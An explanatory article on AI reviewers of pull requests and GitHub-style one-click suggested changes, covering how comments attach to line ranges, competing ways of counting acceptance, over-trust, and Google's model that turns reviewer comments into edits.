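# AI review of pull requests and one-click suggested changes: how comments are tied to lines of code and what developers do with them

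## Code review, AI reviewers and the ways acceptance is counted

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code. Most teams do this on a website. The author posts a set of edits, which GitHub calls a pull request, Google a changelist and Meta a diff. Colleagues comment on it, the author revises it, and eventually someone approves it. In the last few years, teams have also begun to use AI reviewers, which are systems built on language models that read the pull request, comment on particular lines and often include replacement code the author can apply with a click. GitHub offers one as part of Copilot, its AI assistant for programmers. By March 2026, it accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

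The IBM engineer Michael Fagan described formal code inspections in 1976. They had six stages, from planning to follow-up, and took up to three percent of a project's total effort. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents can now take over the inspecting, recounts this history and cites later research that found reviewers catch deep logical faults less reliably than teams assume. Much of the benefit of review comes from making code easier to maintain and helping people learn what it does. DX, which publishes research on developer productivity, cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects, although most developers named finding defects as a main reason for reviewing.

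Some developers value code review most for what they learn from it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company, one of whom called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". AI reviewers do less to support this kind of learning. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) classifies the opening comments of review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Over 95% of those from AI agents either proposed an improvement to the code or reported a defect, while human reviewers also asked what the author had intended and explained the project's conventions.

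### One pull request from submission to merge

Suppose a programmer adds a function to an online shop that turns the text in a quantity box into a number. (The case adapts one from Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*.) She submits a pull request, and the site shows its diff, a display of the change that marks which lines she removed and which she added. Here there are only two lines, both new:

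```
+ def parse_quantity(text):
+     return int(text)
```

An AI reviewer starts automatically and attaches an inline comment to the second line. The comment points out that the text "-3" yields the number -3, though a quantity of zero or less ought to raise an error. Under the explanation sits a suggested change, a block of code meant to replace the commented line:

```
    n = int(text)
    if n < 0:
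        raise ValueError
    return n
```

The author clicks to apply the suggested change, and the site adds it to the pull request as a new commit, or saved set of edits. A human reviewer then opens the diff, notices that an order for zero items still goes through because 0 is not less than 0, and points this out in a reply to the AI comment. The author changes `<` to `<=` in a second commit, replies "fixed" and marks the thread as resolved, which collapses it. GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request* explains that a thread can be resolved by the person who opened the pull request or anyone with write access to the code.

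The human reviewer then leaves a general comment, approves the pull request or requests changes, the three options listed in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. Administrators can require approvals before anyone merges a pull request into the shared code. After approval, the author merges it. Copilot normally leaves only a comment, which does not count towards the required approvals. Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to let Copilot approve pull requests, though this option is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

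### From rule-based checkers to language models

Code review had automated comments well before language models. The first came from static analysers, which check code against fixed rules without running it. Review Bot, an early system described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), placed these findings inside the review itself. *Critique*, by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, recounts that an author at Google who had left stray spaces at the end of a line could preview the correction with one click and apply it with another, so one-click fixes existed before AI reviewers. But static analysers catch only problems that somebody has written a rule for. Researchers next trained neural networks on past reviews to produce comments and edits like those of human reviewers. Recent AI reviewers, which use large language models, can also open other files in the project, use development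 tools and return several findings at once. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, by Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), found that 71% of the test datasets from the language-model era cover some part of the reviewer's own job, such as writing comments, compared with 23% of the earlier ones.

### The author's decision and the reviewer's decision

The author in the example decided whether to change her code. A reviewer who receives AI comments before the author does decides whether to put his own name to a claim about somebody else's code. Both decisions are called acceptance, so it is easy to mistake a figure for one as a figure for the other. If the author applies a wrong suggestion, it goes into the program, whereas she can still reject a wrong comment that the reviewer adopts, though it now has a colleague's authority behind it.

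Even before language models, Google's review tool separated the reviewer's decision to raise a finding from the author's decision to apply a fix. Authors had a button for applying the fix, and reviewers had a "Please fix" button that turned an analyser's finding into an open comment the author had to address. Reviewers now do something similar with AI drafts. Of 996 developers who told Newman and colleagues how they use AI for review, 46% generated comments and posted a selection, 39% edited them before posting, and 23% had them posted automatically as written (respondents could pick several answers). One interviewee avoided running an AI review on a colleague's pull request because that would mean taking responsibility for verifying everything in it.

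### Five measures of acceptance

The narrowest measure is *suggestion applied*, which means the tool recorded that someone put the replacement code into the pull request. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a Meta tool in which pull request authors choose among suggestions from AI, rule-based checkers and human colleagues in one window. The tool archives a suggestion when the author applies it, when the author discards it, or when later edits make it irrelevant, so counting archived suggestions would greatly overstate how many were applied. Counting only applied suggestions leaves out authors who agreed with the comment but typed a different fix.

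*Thread resolved* is easy to collect because GitHub stores it as a downloadable field. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) relies on that field. But people close threads for opposite reasons. Since August 2026, a developer who resolves a Copilot comment can choose "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" as the reason, and all three leave the thread resolved (GitHub, 2026). Google's tool has the same ambiguity because "Done" closes a thread and so does "Ack", which means only that the author has read the comment.

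A third approach ignores what people click and looks at the code, counting a comment as accepted if the *commented line later changed*. *BitsAI-CR* (2025), on an AI reviewer at ByteDance, defines an "Outdated Rate" of this kind:

Outdated Rate = (comments seen by the author whose flagged lines a later commit changed) ÷ (all comments seen by the author)

Some line-based measures count a comment as accepted after any edit to any flagged line, even an edit unrelated to the comment. Zhong and colleagues use a stricter test for comments with replacement code. The exact line must change, the new code must be closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the edit must remain until the pull request merges. They measure closeness as the number of terms two pieces of code share, divided by the number of terms in the longer one. If the new line shares eight of ten terms with the suggestion and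 five of ten with the original, the suggestion counts as adopted. By this test, projects adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. Line-based measures can also miss accepted comments, because an author may fix a fault by adding code around the commented line without changing the line itself.

Another sign of acceptance is a *reply saying it was fixed*. In one part of their analysis, Cynthia and colleagues also count a comment as useful if the developer answered "done" or "fixed in commit" without closing the thread. This captures some real fixes, but it relies on the developer's word. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that had drawn a response but not been adopted, and in 11.2% of them somebody had claimed a fix but no matching commit existed. The company trial in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) relies on similar self-reports, in which developers labelled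 each AI comment to record whether they had implemented it.

The last measure, *comment kept by the reviewer*, is the share of AI-drafted comments that a human reviewer publishes, edited or not. The reviewer makes that choice before the author sees the comments, so the measure doesn't show whether the code changed.

An invented set of 100 AI comments, each with replacement code, shows how far apart the five can lie. The comments go first to a human reviewer, who deletes 40 and posts 60. The authors then respond like this:

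| What the author did | Comments | Thread resolved | Line changed | "Fixed" reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied the suggestion with a click | 15 | yes | yes | no |
| Typed a different fix and replied "fixed" | 14 | yes | yes | yes |
| Replied "fixed" but changed nothing | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Closed the thread as wrong or not worth doing | 12 | yes | no | no |
| Rewrote the line for another reason, no answer | 6 | no | yes | no |
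| Did nothing | 9 | no | no | no |

Of the 100 drafts, the reviewer kept 60%. Authors resolved 45%, changed the commented line for 35%, replied "fixed" to 18% and applied 15%. As shares of the 60 comments that authors saw, the last four figures become 75%, 58%, 30% and 25%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that three quarters of comments were resolved, while a sceptic could truthfully reply that developers applied 15% of the tool's suggestions. Most readers probably have in mind the number of comments that caused an author to alter the code, which is 29, and none of the five measures gives that number.

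Google's AutoCommenter uses a language model to post review comments about coding practices. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that developers clicked a feedback button, favourable or not, on about 10% of these comments in the review tool, but it estimates from a separate comparison of 6,000 pairs of code versions that later edits resolved about 40%.

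### Verification and over-trust

Verification means checking a suggestion, by reading, running or testing it, before relying on it. Even a genuine check can be too weak. If the developer who wrote the quantity function had tested the suggested code with "-3", the example in the comment, she would have seen the error she wanted and moved on, but only a test with "0" exposes the remaining fault.

Alenezi used artificial revision histories of small programs to measure how often different checks miss a fault that is still there. Testing only the reviewer's own example missed the fault in 37% of such cases. With three different test cases the figure fell to 11%, and with five to about 3%. Treating a changed line as proof of repair missed it in 73%. Alenezi wrote the incomplete fixes to pass the reviewer's example, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real projects.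 The ranking of the checks is more informative. A changed line is poor evidence of a repair, and one passing test is not much better when the fix is partial.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that research on automation divides over-trust into errors of commission, where people accept machine output that a check would have shown to be wrong, and errors of omission, where they fail to look because the machine reported nothing. Merging the version with `n < 0` would have been an error of commission. If the AI reviewer had posted no comment on the function and the human reviewer had skipped it for that reason, merging the same fault would have been an error of omission. An acceptance rate can't measure errors of omission, because there is no comment to accept. Opportunities for them are common, since 54% of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues on this point said that AI comments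 missed important issues at least half the time. The opposite failing is under-reliance, which *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes as rejecting useful contributions despite sufficient evidence for them.

A high acceptance rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose authors apply 90 of 100 suggestions. If those 90 were right and the authors tested each one, the rate reflects good suggestions and careful authors. If only 60 of the 100 were right, the authors applied at least 30 faulty edits. If most of the suggestions removed stray spaces, the rate may show little more than that applying them was easier than disputing them. A low rate is also hard to interpret, because developers can reject correct comments. ByteDance's AI reviewer once flagged a bare number "100", correctly by the standards of the programming language, and the developer marked the comment with a dislike.

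Telling these cases apart also requires knowing whether the suggestion was right and what the person did before accepting it. Surveys provide partial evidence of the second. Of 1,202 developers who told Newman and colleagues how they respond to AI comments, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid or relevant. Yet 46% of those asked about overreliance said that, at least half the time, they worried their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI. Both answers can be true, because a reviewer can check every comment without reading the lines that have none.

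## GitHub's suggested changes: from a line comment to a commit

GitHub launched suggested changes in October 2018. Until then, a reviewer who wanted a particular edit had to describe it or paste code into a comment. The author then made the edit by hand and the reviewer checked it. Bouraffa, Pham and Maalej point out in *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?* (2025) that a misunderstanding could make them repeat these steps. AI reviewers, including GitHub's Copilot, now use suggested changes too.

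### File, commit, side and lines

GitHub lets a reviewer comment on one line of a diff by clicking beside it, or on several by dragging across their line numbers. Programs can post the same comments through an API, a channel for requests from other software. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request review comments* lists what such a request contains besides the text of the comment:

- `path`: the file
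- `commit_id`: the exact saved version of the code that the comment is about
- `side`: which of the two versions in the diff the comment refers to
- `line`: the commented line, or the last line of a range
- `start_line`: the first line, if the comment covers a range

The side matters because the two versions can number their lines differently. If the author deleted a line near the top, line 12 of the old version and line 12 of the new one contain different code. `LEFT` refers to deleted lines in the old version, and `RIGHT` refers to added lines and unchanged lines shown for context in the new version. GitHub applies suggested changes only on the right side, because a deleted line leaves nothing to replace.

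For years reviewers could comment only on changed lines and the three lines around them. GitHub's *Pull request “Files changed” public preview now supports commenting on unchanged lines* (2025) announced a gradual release that lets reviewers comment on any line of a changed file. A reviewer can now suggest a fix to an old function that the new code has broken, as long as the pull request changes the file containing that function. At launch, programs had only limited access to this feature, which put AI reviewers at a disadvantage.

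### The block and the range it replaces

Suppose the online shop has a five-line file that works out the price of an order, and all five lines are new in the pull request. The shop takes 5 off any order of 50 or more, but line 3 misses an order of exactly 50:

```
1  def order_total(price, quantity):
2      total = price * quantity
3      if total > 50:
4          total = total - 5
5      return total
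```

A reviewer selects lines 3 and 4, clicks the suggestion button and edits the text so that the comment contains this:

````
```suggestion
    if total >= 50:
        total = total - 5
```
````

The three backticks normally mark off code in a GitHub comment, and the word "suggestion" after them lets a developer apply that code as a change. The block holds only the new text, without line numbers or plus and minus signs, because the comment already records the range of lines to change. When somebody applies the suggestion, GitHub replaces the whole range with the contents of the block. In this example, two new lines replace lines 3 and 4, and an order of 50 now costs 45.

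The block always replaces at least one existing line, so a reviewer can't use it to insert a new line on its own. The bug report *cannot handle addition only suggestions* gives the workaround of grouping the new line with the one before or after it. To add a line above `return total`, the reviewer selects line 5 and writes a block with the new line followed by `return total`.

All this depends on the range being right. If the reviewer attaches the same two-line block to line 3 alone, the old line 4 survives underneath it:

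```
1  def order_total(price, quantity):
2      total = price * quantity
3      if total >= 50:
4          total = total - 5
5          total = total - 5
6      return total
```

The customer now gets the discount twice, and an order of 60 costs 50 instead of 55. If the range runs one line too far, from 3 to 5, the suggestion deletes the last line:

```
1  def order_total(price, quantity):
2      total = price * quantity
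3      if total >= 50:
4          total = total - 5
```

This function calculates a total but never returns it. Both versions are valid Python, so the program loads without an error. The mistakes are also hard to spot from the suggestion alone. In the first case, the author sees two sensible lines replace one and has to remember that the line below already subtracts 5.

AI reviewers have made this mistake. A commit message in *Claude Code Action*, Anthropic's software for running its Claude models on GitHub, describes suggestions that duplicated the opening line of a function. Claude had included that line in its replacement code although it was outside the selected range. The developers then gave the model detailed instructions and examples, so a correct result still depended on the model following them. Conventional code can get the range wrong too. chingor13 (2020) fixed a Google tool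 that turned a set of edits into suggestions. The tool had taken line numbers from the edited file, but GitHub needed those of the file in the pull request. With that error, an edit that added two lines near the top would have placed every later suggestion two lines too low.

GitLab, a rival site that calls pull requests "merge requests", puts the range of lines to replace in the suggestion block itself. According to GitLab's *Suggest changes*, the block's opening line gives two offsets from the commented line, so `suggestion:-2+2` replaces the lines from two above it to two below. Each offset can be up to 100 lines. For the shop's discount, a comment on line 3 would need `suggestion:-0+1` to replace lines 3 and 4. `suggestion:-0+0` would replace only line 3, and the customer would get the double discount.

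### Committing, batching and credit

To apply a suggestion, a developer clicks "Commit suggestion", types a short message describing the change and clicks "Commit changes". GitHub then adds the change as a commit to the pull request's branch, which holds the proposed code. According to GitHub's *Incorporating feedback in your pull request*, anyone with write access to the repository, the project's store of code, can do this. Outside contributors often work in a fork, their own copy of the repository. Maintainers can apply suggestions to a pull request from a fork if the pull request's author has allowed them to edit it. A count of applied suggestions can therefore include some applied by people other than the author.

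The first version of the feature handled one line at a time and made a new commit for every suggestion. GitHub's *Suggested changes*, a review of the first two weeks, reports that the most frequent requests by far were for multi-line suggestions and a way to accept several suggestions in one commit. GitHub's *Multi-line code suggestions general availability* (2020) announced multi-line suggestions for all users. To accept several suggestions in one commit, a developer now clicks "Add suggestion to batch" on each one and then commits the batch. In the redesigned diff page, a dialog lets her review the whole batch first, according to GitHub's *Pull request “Files changed” public preview and merge experience* (2025).

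A batch can contain only one suggestion per line, according to an error message in GitHub's interface. Suggestions on different lines can still be incompatible. For example, one might rename `total` on line 2 while another still uses the old name on line 3. Each could have been reasonable when its reviewer wrote it, but nobody sees the combined result until the batch is committed.

GitHub lists everyone who suggested a change in the commit as a co-author, along with the person who applied the changes. GitHub also records that person as the committer. GitLab names the person who made the suggestion as the commit's author, unless a batch combines suggestions from several people, in which case the author is whoever applied the batch. Some projects don't let people approve a merge request they have added commits to, so a reviewer who applies a mixed batch there can no longer approve the merge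 request.

GitLab also marks the suggestion as applied and resolves the thread. But developers resolve threads to reject suggestions too, so on GitLab, as on GitHub, a thread's resolved status alone doesn't show whether the suggestion was applied.

### When the lines change first

The author may edit the file before anyone applies the suggestion. If she only adds lines elsewhere, the comment stays current even if the commented lines move. If the commented line itself changes, GitHub labels the conversation "Outdated". In 2018, GitHub narrowed this rule so that only a change to the exact line the comment is attached to triggers the label (*Precision review comment outdating*).

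An outdated comment disappears from the diff. In *Review comments not shown in "Files changed"*, renozao asked why, and the accepted answer was that GitHub hides these comments intentionally. The software can't determine whether a comment on the old line still makes sense for the new one. The full conversation remains on the pull request's main page.

GitHub also blocks outdated suggestions, which keeps a developer from overwriting newer code with a fix for older code. But if the author corrects a spelling mistake on line 3 before she reads the comments, she can no longer click to accept the discount fix. She has to type it herself, so it isn't counted as an applied suggestion.

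The rule doesn't protect against changes to the surrounding code. For example, a suggestion might call a function defined further up the file, which the author then renames. She can still apply the suggestion because the commented line hasn't changed, but the resulting code fails.

A suggestion can also end up on the wrong line if the code changes while the reviewer is still typing. Atlassian's *Pull request diff suggestions are incorrectly shown if the code is changed* describes this bug in Bitbucket, its code-hosting site. A reviewer begins a suggestion for line 12, but before he saves it, somebody adds lines above and the code moves to line 15. The saved suggestion looks right until the reviewer refreshes the page, and then it appears against whatever is now on line 12.

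### What the click leaves out

With a suggested change, the author of a pull request goes straight from reading an edit to committing it. Developers like this. One respondent to a survey in *Understanding the Impact of GitHub Suggested Changes on Recommendations between Developers* (Brown and Parnin, 2020) was glad to accept changes "right away, without requiring copy pasting and committing on my side". But an author who copies the edit into her own editor can run the program before committing, and one who accepts it right away skips that check. The reviewer, who typed the code into a comment box, may not have run it either.

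The click still creates an ordinary commit, so any automated tests the project runs on new commits will run on this one too. They run after the code has entered the pull request and, in most projects, before it merges. The tests catch only errors that affect the cases they cover. A test with an order of 20 passes despite the double discount, because the discount doesn't apply to that order, while a test with an order of 60 fails. The version without `return total` fails both tests. Projects can also make some checks optional, and GitHub lets a pull request merge even if an optional check fails.

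So an author who commits a suggestion with one click relies on the project's tests, which may not exist, instead of checking the change herself. That is reasonable for a misspelled word in a comment but riskier for a condition like the one on line 3, because the existing tests probably miss the boundary where the fault lies. Otherwise the original code would have failed them.

### How an AI reviewer posts the same block

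An AI reviewer has no diff page to click on. It sends GitHub a request with the fields described above. For the shop's discount the request would look like this, with the commit's identifier shortened and `\n` standing for a line break:

````
{
  "body": "An order of exactly 50 misses the discount.\n\n```suggestion\n    if total >= 50:\n        total = total - 5\n```",
  "commit_id": "6dcb09b5",
  "path": "orders.py",
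  "start_line": 3,
  "start_side": "RIGHT",
  "line": 4,
  "side": "RIGHT"
}
````

The pull request's author sees the same comment and button whether the reviewer is a person or an AI. A person sets the range by dragging across visible lines, while a language model has to generate the line numbers 3 and 4 and a suggestion block that fits them exactly. In *Claude Code Action*, the instructions for the model's commenting tool require the block to be a complete replacement for the whole selected range.

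The code can also change while the model is reviewing it. GitHub warns that a comment posted against an older commit may already be outdated if a later commit has modified the line. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a reviewer that takes 20 minutes on average, long enough for an author to push another commit. If a finding's line is no longer in the diff, the finding appears in the general text of the review. Anthropic also lists every finding on a separate page, in case GitHub rejects a comment because its line has moved. The findings do not approve or block the merge.

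Teams can have Anthropic's reviewer run again after every push and resolve its own threads once it finds the problem fixed. Clicking to apply a suggestion only commits it, so the new review provides a check on the result. Each review costs $15 to $25 on average. An author who applies four suggestions separately could trigger four reviews, while applying them as a batch would trigger one.

Some vendors withhold a suggested change when they doubt it is attached to the right line. Qodex keeps the review comment but removes the replacement code if the cited line is blank, a code comment, an import or a lone brace, because a real fault is unlikely to be there and applying the change would overwrite the wrong code.

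Qodo, another company that sells an AI reviewer, offers a committable suggestion only when the finding concerns particular lines, the fix stays within one file and the new code is five lines or fewer. It excludes fixes that involve complex logic or might have side effects. Part of the reason is that a suggestion replaces one range in one file, so renaming a function and updating its callers in three other files would take several suggestions, and applying only some of them would break the program. A short fix is also easier to check by eye, which matters when the author isn't going to run it.

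Qodo tells customers that these suggestions "won't introduce new issues", but a few sentences later advises them to review each one before applying it. The advice to review is sounder, because suggestions that would fit within the size limits can still introduce bugs. The double discount came from a two-line block in a single file, as did the mistake over a quantity of zero in the earlier example, where the suggestion ran to four lines.

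### What people did with suggestions from people

In the feature's first two weeks, human reviewers made over 100,000 suggestions. GitHub found that nearly 4% of all new review comments contained one, and that more than 10% of reviewers had tried it. These figures cover the launch period, when people experiment with new features, and GitHub didn't say how many suggestions developers applied.

Brown and Parnin collected 17,712 suggested changes from 22 of the most-forked projects on GitHub and compared them with 6,937 ordinary review comments that also contained code. Developers accepted 59.6% of the suggested changes and 0.9% of the code in ordinary comments.

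Part of this large gap comes from the method. GitHub's API didn't report whether anyone had applied a suggestion, so Brown and Parnin searched later commits to the same file for the suggested code. This works well for suggested changes, which are committed exactly as written, but badly for code in ordinary comments, which may be a rough sketch or a quotation of the existing code. If an author takes the idea but uses a different variable name, the method counts the suggestion as rejected. The 0.9% is probably far too low an estimate of how often authors followed such comments. Researchers have since had to ask separately whether clickable code makes developers more likely to resolve AI comments.

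Nearly half of the suggestions behind the 59.6% rate, 8,525, came from one project that makes software for keyboards, so the rate depends heavily on its maintainers' habits. Still, it is close to the 56.5% that Zhong and colleagues later found for human suggestions using a stricter test. Somewhat over half seems a fair benchmark for suggestions between people in open-source projects. People leave many of their colleagues' suggestions unused, so an AI reviewer shouldn't be expected to approach 100%.

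Few of these suggestions fixed defects. In a random sample of 100, Brown and Parnin found that 36 changed only documentation, comments or spelling, 34 improved working code, 16 corrected faults and 14 dealt with formatting. Bouraffa and colleagues gathered 8,672 suggestions from 46 projects and classified those that came with a written explanation. Of the 1,775 on which their two coders agreed, 49% were improvements, 26% documentation changes, 17% style changes and 8% defect fixes.

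In Brown and Parnin's data, pull request authors applied the suggested changes they accepted in a median of 0.3 days, compared with 0.7 days for accepted code from ordinary comments, though the second figure is based on only 65 cases. Pull requests containing code suggestions of either kind had a median time to merge of 5.0 days, compared with 1.1 days for the rest. Pull requests with suggested changes were also bigger, with a median of 133 changed lines against 26, and drew more discussion.

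Bouraffa and colleagues tried to account for such differences with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They controlled for the size of the pull request, the number of comments and the submitter's standing in the project. Pull requests with suggestions still took about 104 hours longer to merge or close. They were also about 11 percentage points more likely to be merged. The raw merge rates were 76.2% with suggestions and 65.7% without.

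These results do not show that suggestions cause either effect. The model accounts for only about 9% of the variation in merging and 7% in time. Reviewers may write replacement code mainly for pull requests they already expect to merge, and a pull request that stays open for weeks has more time to collect suggestions. Brown and Parnin counted ordinary comments with code as well as suggested changes, and did not make the model's adjustments. They found almost identical merge rates of 69.4% with code suggestions and 69.3% without.

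The code didn't become noticeably simpler either. Bouraffa and colleagues inserted each suggestion into a copy of the original code and recalculated its cognitive complexity, which measures how hard the logic is to follow but not whether it is correct. The score stayed the same in 92.7% of the functions, fell in 5.4% and rose in 1.9%. They did this whether or not the author had accepted the suggestion, so the result describes what reviewers proposed. It is about what one would expect from edits that mostly rename things, reword documentation or tidy a line or two.

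Contributors' willingness to accept a suggestion depended partly on who made it. Bouraffa and colleagues surveyed 121 contributors in the spring of 2021, before language models were widely used in code review. Of those who had received suggestions, 54.4% said they were more likely to accept one from a member of the organisation that owned the project, and 8.8% said the same of a first-time contributor. Relying on a colleague's standing is sensible when the colleague knows the code, but it can also lead developers to accept a suggestion without checking it.

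Most survey respondents who answered a question about automating suggestions wanted automation only for simple matters such as formatting and typos, and some thought existing checkers already handled these. Several worried that bots would flood pull requests with trivial remarks. One respondent said, "I could not stand suggestions that would be flawed even 10% of the time".

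## Google: edits generated from a human reviewer's comment

On GitHub, somebody has to write the replacement code before anyone can click to apply it. Google built an assistant that uses a model to generate the edit from a human reviewer's ordinary comment. *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of it, the first of which was in use across the company by May 2023. The model belongs to an earlier generation than those behind current AI reviewers, so its success rates are out of date. The paper is still useful because it counts how many suggestions dropped out at each step between the comment and the changed code.

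Reviewers at Google write millions of comments a year. Authors spend about 60 minutes of active work on a changelist between sending it for review and submitting it, and the time needed to address comments grows almost in proportion to their number. They spend much of that time looking up a library function or a local convention and typing a fix that they and the reviewer already agree on. The team chose to automate the fix rather than the comment partly because earlier research had found machine-written review comments less helpful than human ones. Because a human writes the comment, even a bad suggestion usually responds to a real request, whereas an AI reviewer's comment may report a problem that doesn't exist.

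### From the comment to a diff

The assistant skips comments from automated tools, comments about a whole file or changelist, and comments for which the reviewer has already written a fix. For the rest, it takes the file as the reviewer saw it and inserts the review comment into the source, disguised as a programmer's note. The note goes in at the first line the comment is attached to. If a Google reviewer had noticed the missing discount in the online shop's code, the model's input would look like this:

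```
# [*] Task: Please fix the code-review comments.
def order_total(price, quantity):
    total = price * quantity
    # [*] an order of exactly 50 should get the discount too
    if total > 50:
        total = total - 5
    return total
```

The top line states the task because Google trained the same model for several jobs, including repairing failed builds and renaming variables. If the file is too long for the model, the assistant removes the lines farthest from the comment. The model then outputs a diff:

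```
     total = price * quantity
-    if total > 50:
+    if total >= 50:
         total = total - 5
```

Only the first line of the range a reviewer selects affects the model's input, so selecting lines 3 and 4 gives the same input as selecting only line 3. The edit is a diff that shows which old lines to remove and which new lines replace them, so the model can change code outside the range, for example by adding an import elsewhere in the file. This also makes the double discount from a badly chosen range less likely.

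The team trained the model on more than 3 billion examples of programming work, about 60 million of them from code review. Each code review example contained a comment, the code at the time and the edit the author then made. The team then trained the model further on human comments about particular lines. Its ability to find the right edit improved by more than 20% when the team kept only comments that authors had accepted at once with the single reply "Done." With this filter, the model learned mostly from comments where the reviewer and author agreed on the fix.

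### Precision, recall and the confidence threshold

Every edit comes with a probability, which the assistant treats as the model's confidence. It shows only edits above a threshold. To set the threshold, the team ran the model on a few months of reviews that it had kept out of the training data and compared the results with what authors had actually done. Two measures matter here:

Precision = correct edits shown ÷ all edits shown

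Recall = correct edits shown ÷ all comments

Suppose the model generates one edit for each of 100 comments. These invented figures show what happens as the threshold falls:

| Minimum confidence | Edits shown | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60 | 24 | 36 | 40% | 24% |

With a lower threshold, more authors get help, but they also see more wrong edits. The extra edits are also less accurate than the average edit. Precision falls only from 50% to 40% between the last two rows, but 16 of the 20 added edits are wrong.

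Google started with a target precision of 70%, which early users found too cautious. It then lowered the target to 50%, and neither acceptance nor users' ratings fell. Frömmgen and Kharatyan (2023) explain in *Resolving code review comments with ML* that a higher target leaves fewer edits to show, while wrong edits take up developers' time and reduce their trust. In the second version, Google lowered the target to 40% because reviewers could now reject bad edits before the code's authors saw them. It also set a separate threshold for each programming language, since a single threshold worked less well.

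The team tuned the model to reproduce the author's edit exactly, and these measurements count an edit as correct only if it matches. If the author wrote `if total >= 50:` and the model produced `if not total < 50:`, the edit would count as wrong although it does the same thing. At a precision of 50%, some of the half counted as wrong may therefore still work. An edit that matches may also be faulty, because the author's own fix may have been wrong.

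Results on stored reviews also overstated performance in daily use. Frömmgen and colleagues report a recall of over 66% at 50% precision on stored reviews. In live use, even the second version, with its lower threshold, offered an edit for only 49% of comments. Recall can't exceed the share of comments that get an edit, so the stored comments must have been easier than those reviewers wrote in live use.

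### Edits the assistant withholds

The model assigned high confidence to some bad edits. The team looked for recurring mistakes in samples and unfavourable feedback, then added filters that remove edits with those mistakes regardless of confidence.

One filter drops edits more than five lines away from the comment. A request about one condition seldom calls for a change much further down, and the code's author has to work out why a distant edit is there. With this filter, the share of previewed edits that got a thumbs-down fell from 8.5% to 6.7%. This is only modest evidence because the team found thumbs-down clicks hard to interpret. Some developers used them to complain about the reviewer's comment rather than the edit.

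Another filter removes edits that add a TODO comment instead of making the requested change. Asked to fix the discount, for example, the model might have added `# TODO: handle orders of exactly 50` and left the condition unchanged. It presumably learned to do this from human authors. Users gave such edits a thumbs-down because they seem to address the reviewer's comment, but the program still charges the wrong price.

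The assistant also withholds edits that only delete code, because the model sometimes responded to a criticism by removing the whole block the comment was attached to, including functionality that was meant to be there. Reviewers occasionally do want code deleted, and the filter blocks those edits too, but the team accepted this to protect users' trust.

These filters address common mistakes that are easy to recognise by their form, but they can't catch an edit that uses the wrong comparison if it is short and next to the comment.

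### When the code has moved on

Authors often keep working while they wait for a review, and reviewers sometimes comment on an older version, so the model's edit may no longer fit the current code. Google then opens a three-way merge, whereas GitHub would block the outdated suggestion.

Say the author has renamed `total` to `subtotal` since the reviewer saw the code. The merge starts from these versions of the line:

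```
Reviewed version:    if total > 50:
Model's edit:        if total >= 50:
Author's version:    if subtotal > 50:
```

Checking the model's edit and the author's current code against the reviewed version reveals that the model changed the comparison and the author changed the name. The merge window shows the model's edit on one side, the author's current code on the other and the result in the middle. Here she would keep both changes and get `if subtotal >= 50:`.

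The merge window opens in the code author's editor rather than on the review page. Frömmgen and Kharatyan found that conflicts had often made edits impossible to apply from the review page. After they added a button leading to the merge, fewer than 30% of applied edits went in through the editor and the rest through the review page. Merging takes more effort than a click, but the code author sees the edit beside her current code and can run the program in the editor.

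### Two versions compared

The second version, V2, differed from the first, V1, in two visible ways. Reviewers now saw the edit while writing the comment, and authors no longer had to click a button before seeing anything of it. For every 100 comments from human reviewers, Frömmgen and colleagues report these totals:

| Stage | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model produced a sufficiently confident edit | 34.3 | 49.0 |
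| Reviewer let the edit through | no such step | 33.1 |
| Author previewed the edit | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Author applied the edit | 4.9 | 7.5 |

The largest loss in V1 was of edits that authors never opened. They opened fewer than a third of the edits offered, so we don't know what they would have thought of the rest. Some disagreed with the reviewer, and others probably found it quicker to type the fix than to inspect one. Placement also mattered. In early tests, the edit appeared in a separate box away from the comment it answered, and authors previewed only about 20% of the edits. Putting a "Show ML-edit" button inside the comment raised this to about 30% at launch, or about 40% according to the earlier account by Frömmgen and Kharatyan.

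The two figures of 10.7 measure different behaviours. In V1, previewing meant clicking to see the edit for the first time. In V2, authors automatically saw a small version and previewing meant clicking to see the whole edit, so they already had some idea whether they wanted it. Almost all the V2 edits that authors previewed but didn't apply needed a three-way merge. So although authors applied 46% of previewed edits in V1 and 70% in V2, the rise doesn't show that they thought the edits were that much better.

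Dividing applied edits by all the edits the model produced avoids this problem. The result is nearly the same for both versions, at 14.3% for V1 and 15.3% for V2. At V1's rate, V2's 49.0 edits would have led to 7.0 applied ones, close to the actual 7.5, so most of the gain matches the increase in the number of edits. The rate would be expected to fall, because edits admitted by a lower threshold should be worse on average. The reviewer's check, the new display and improvements to the model may each have helped to prevent that, but the team did not run a separate experiment for each change.

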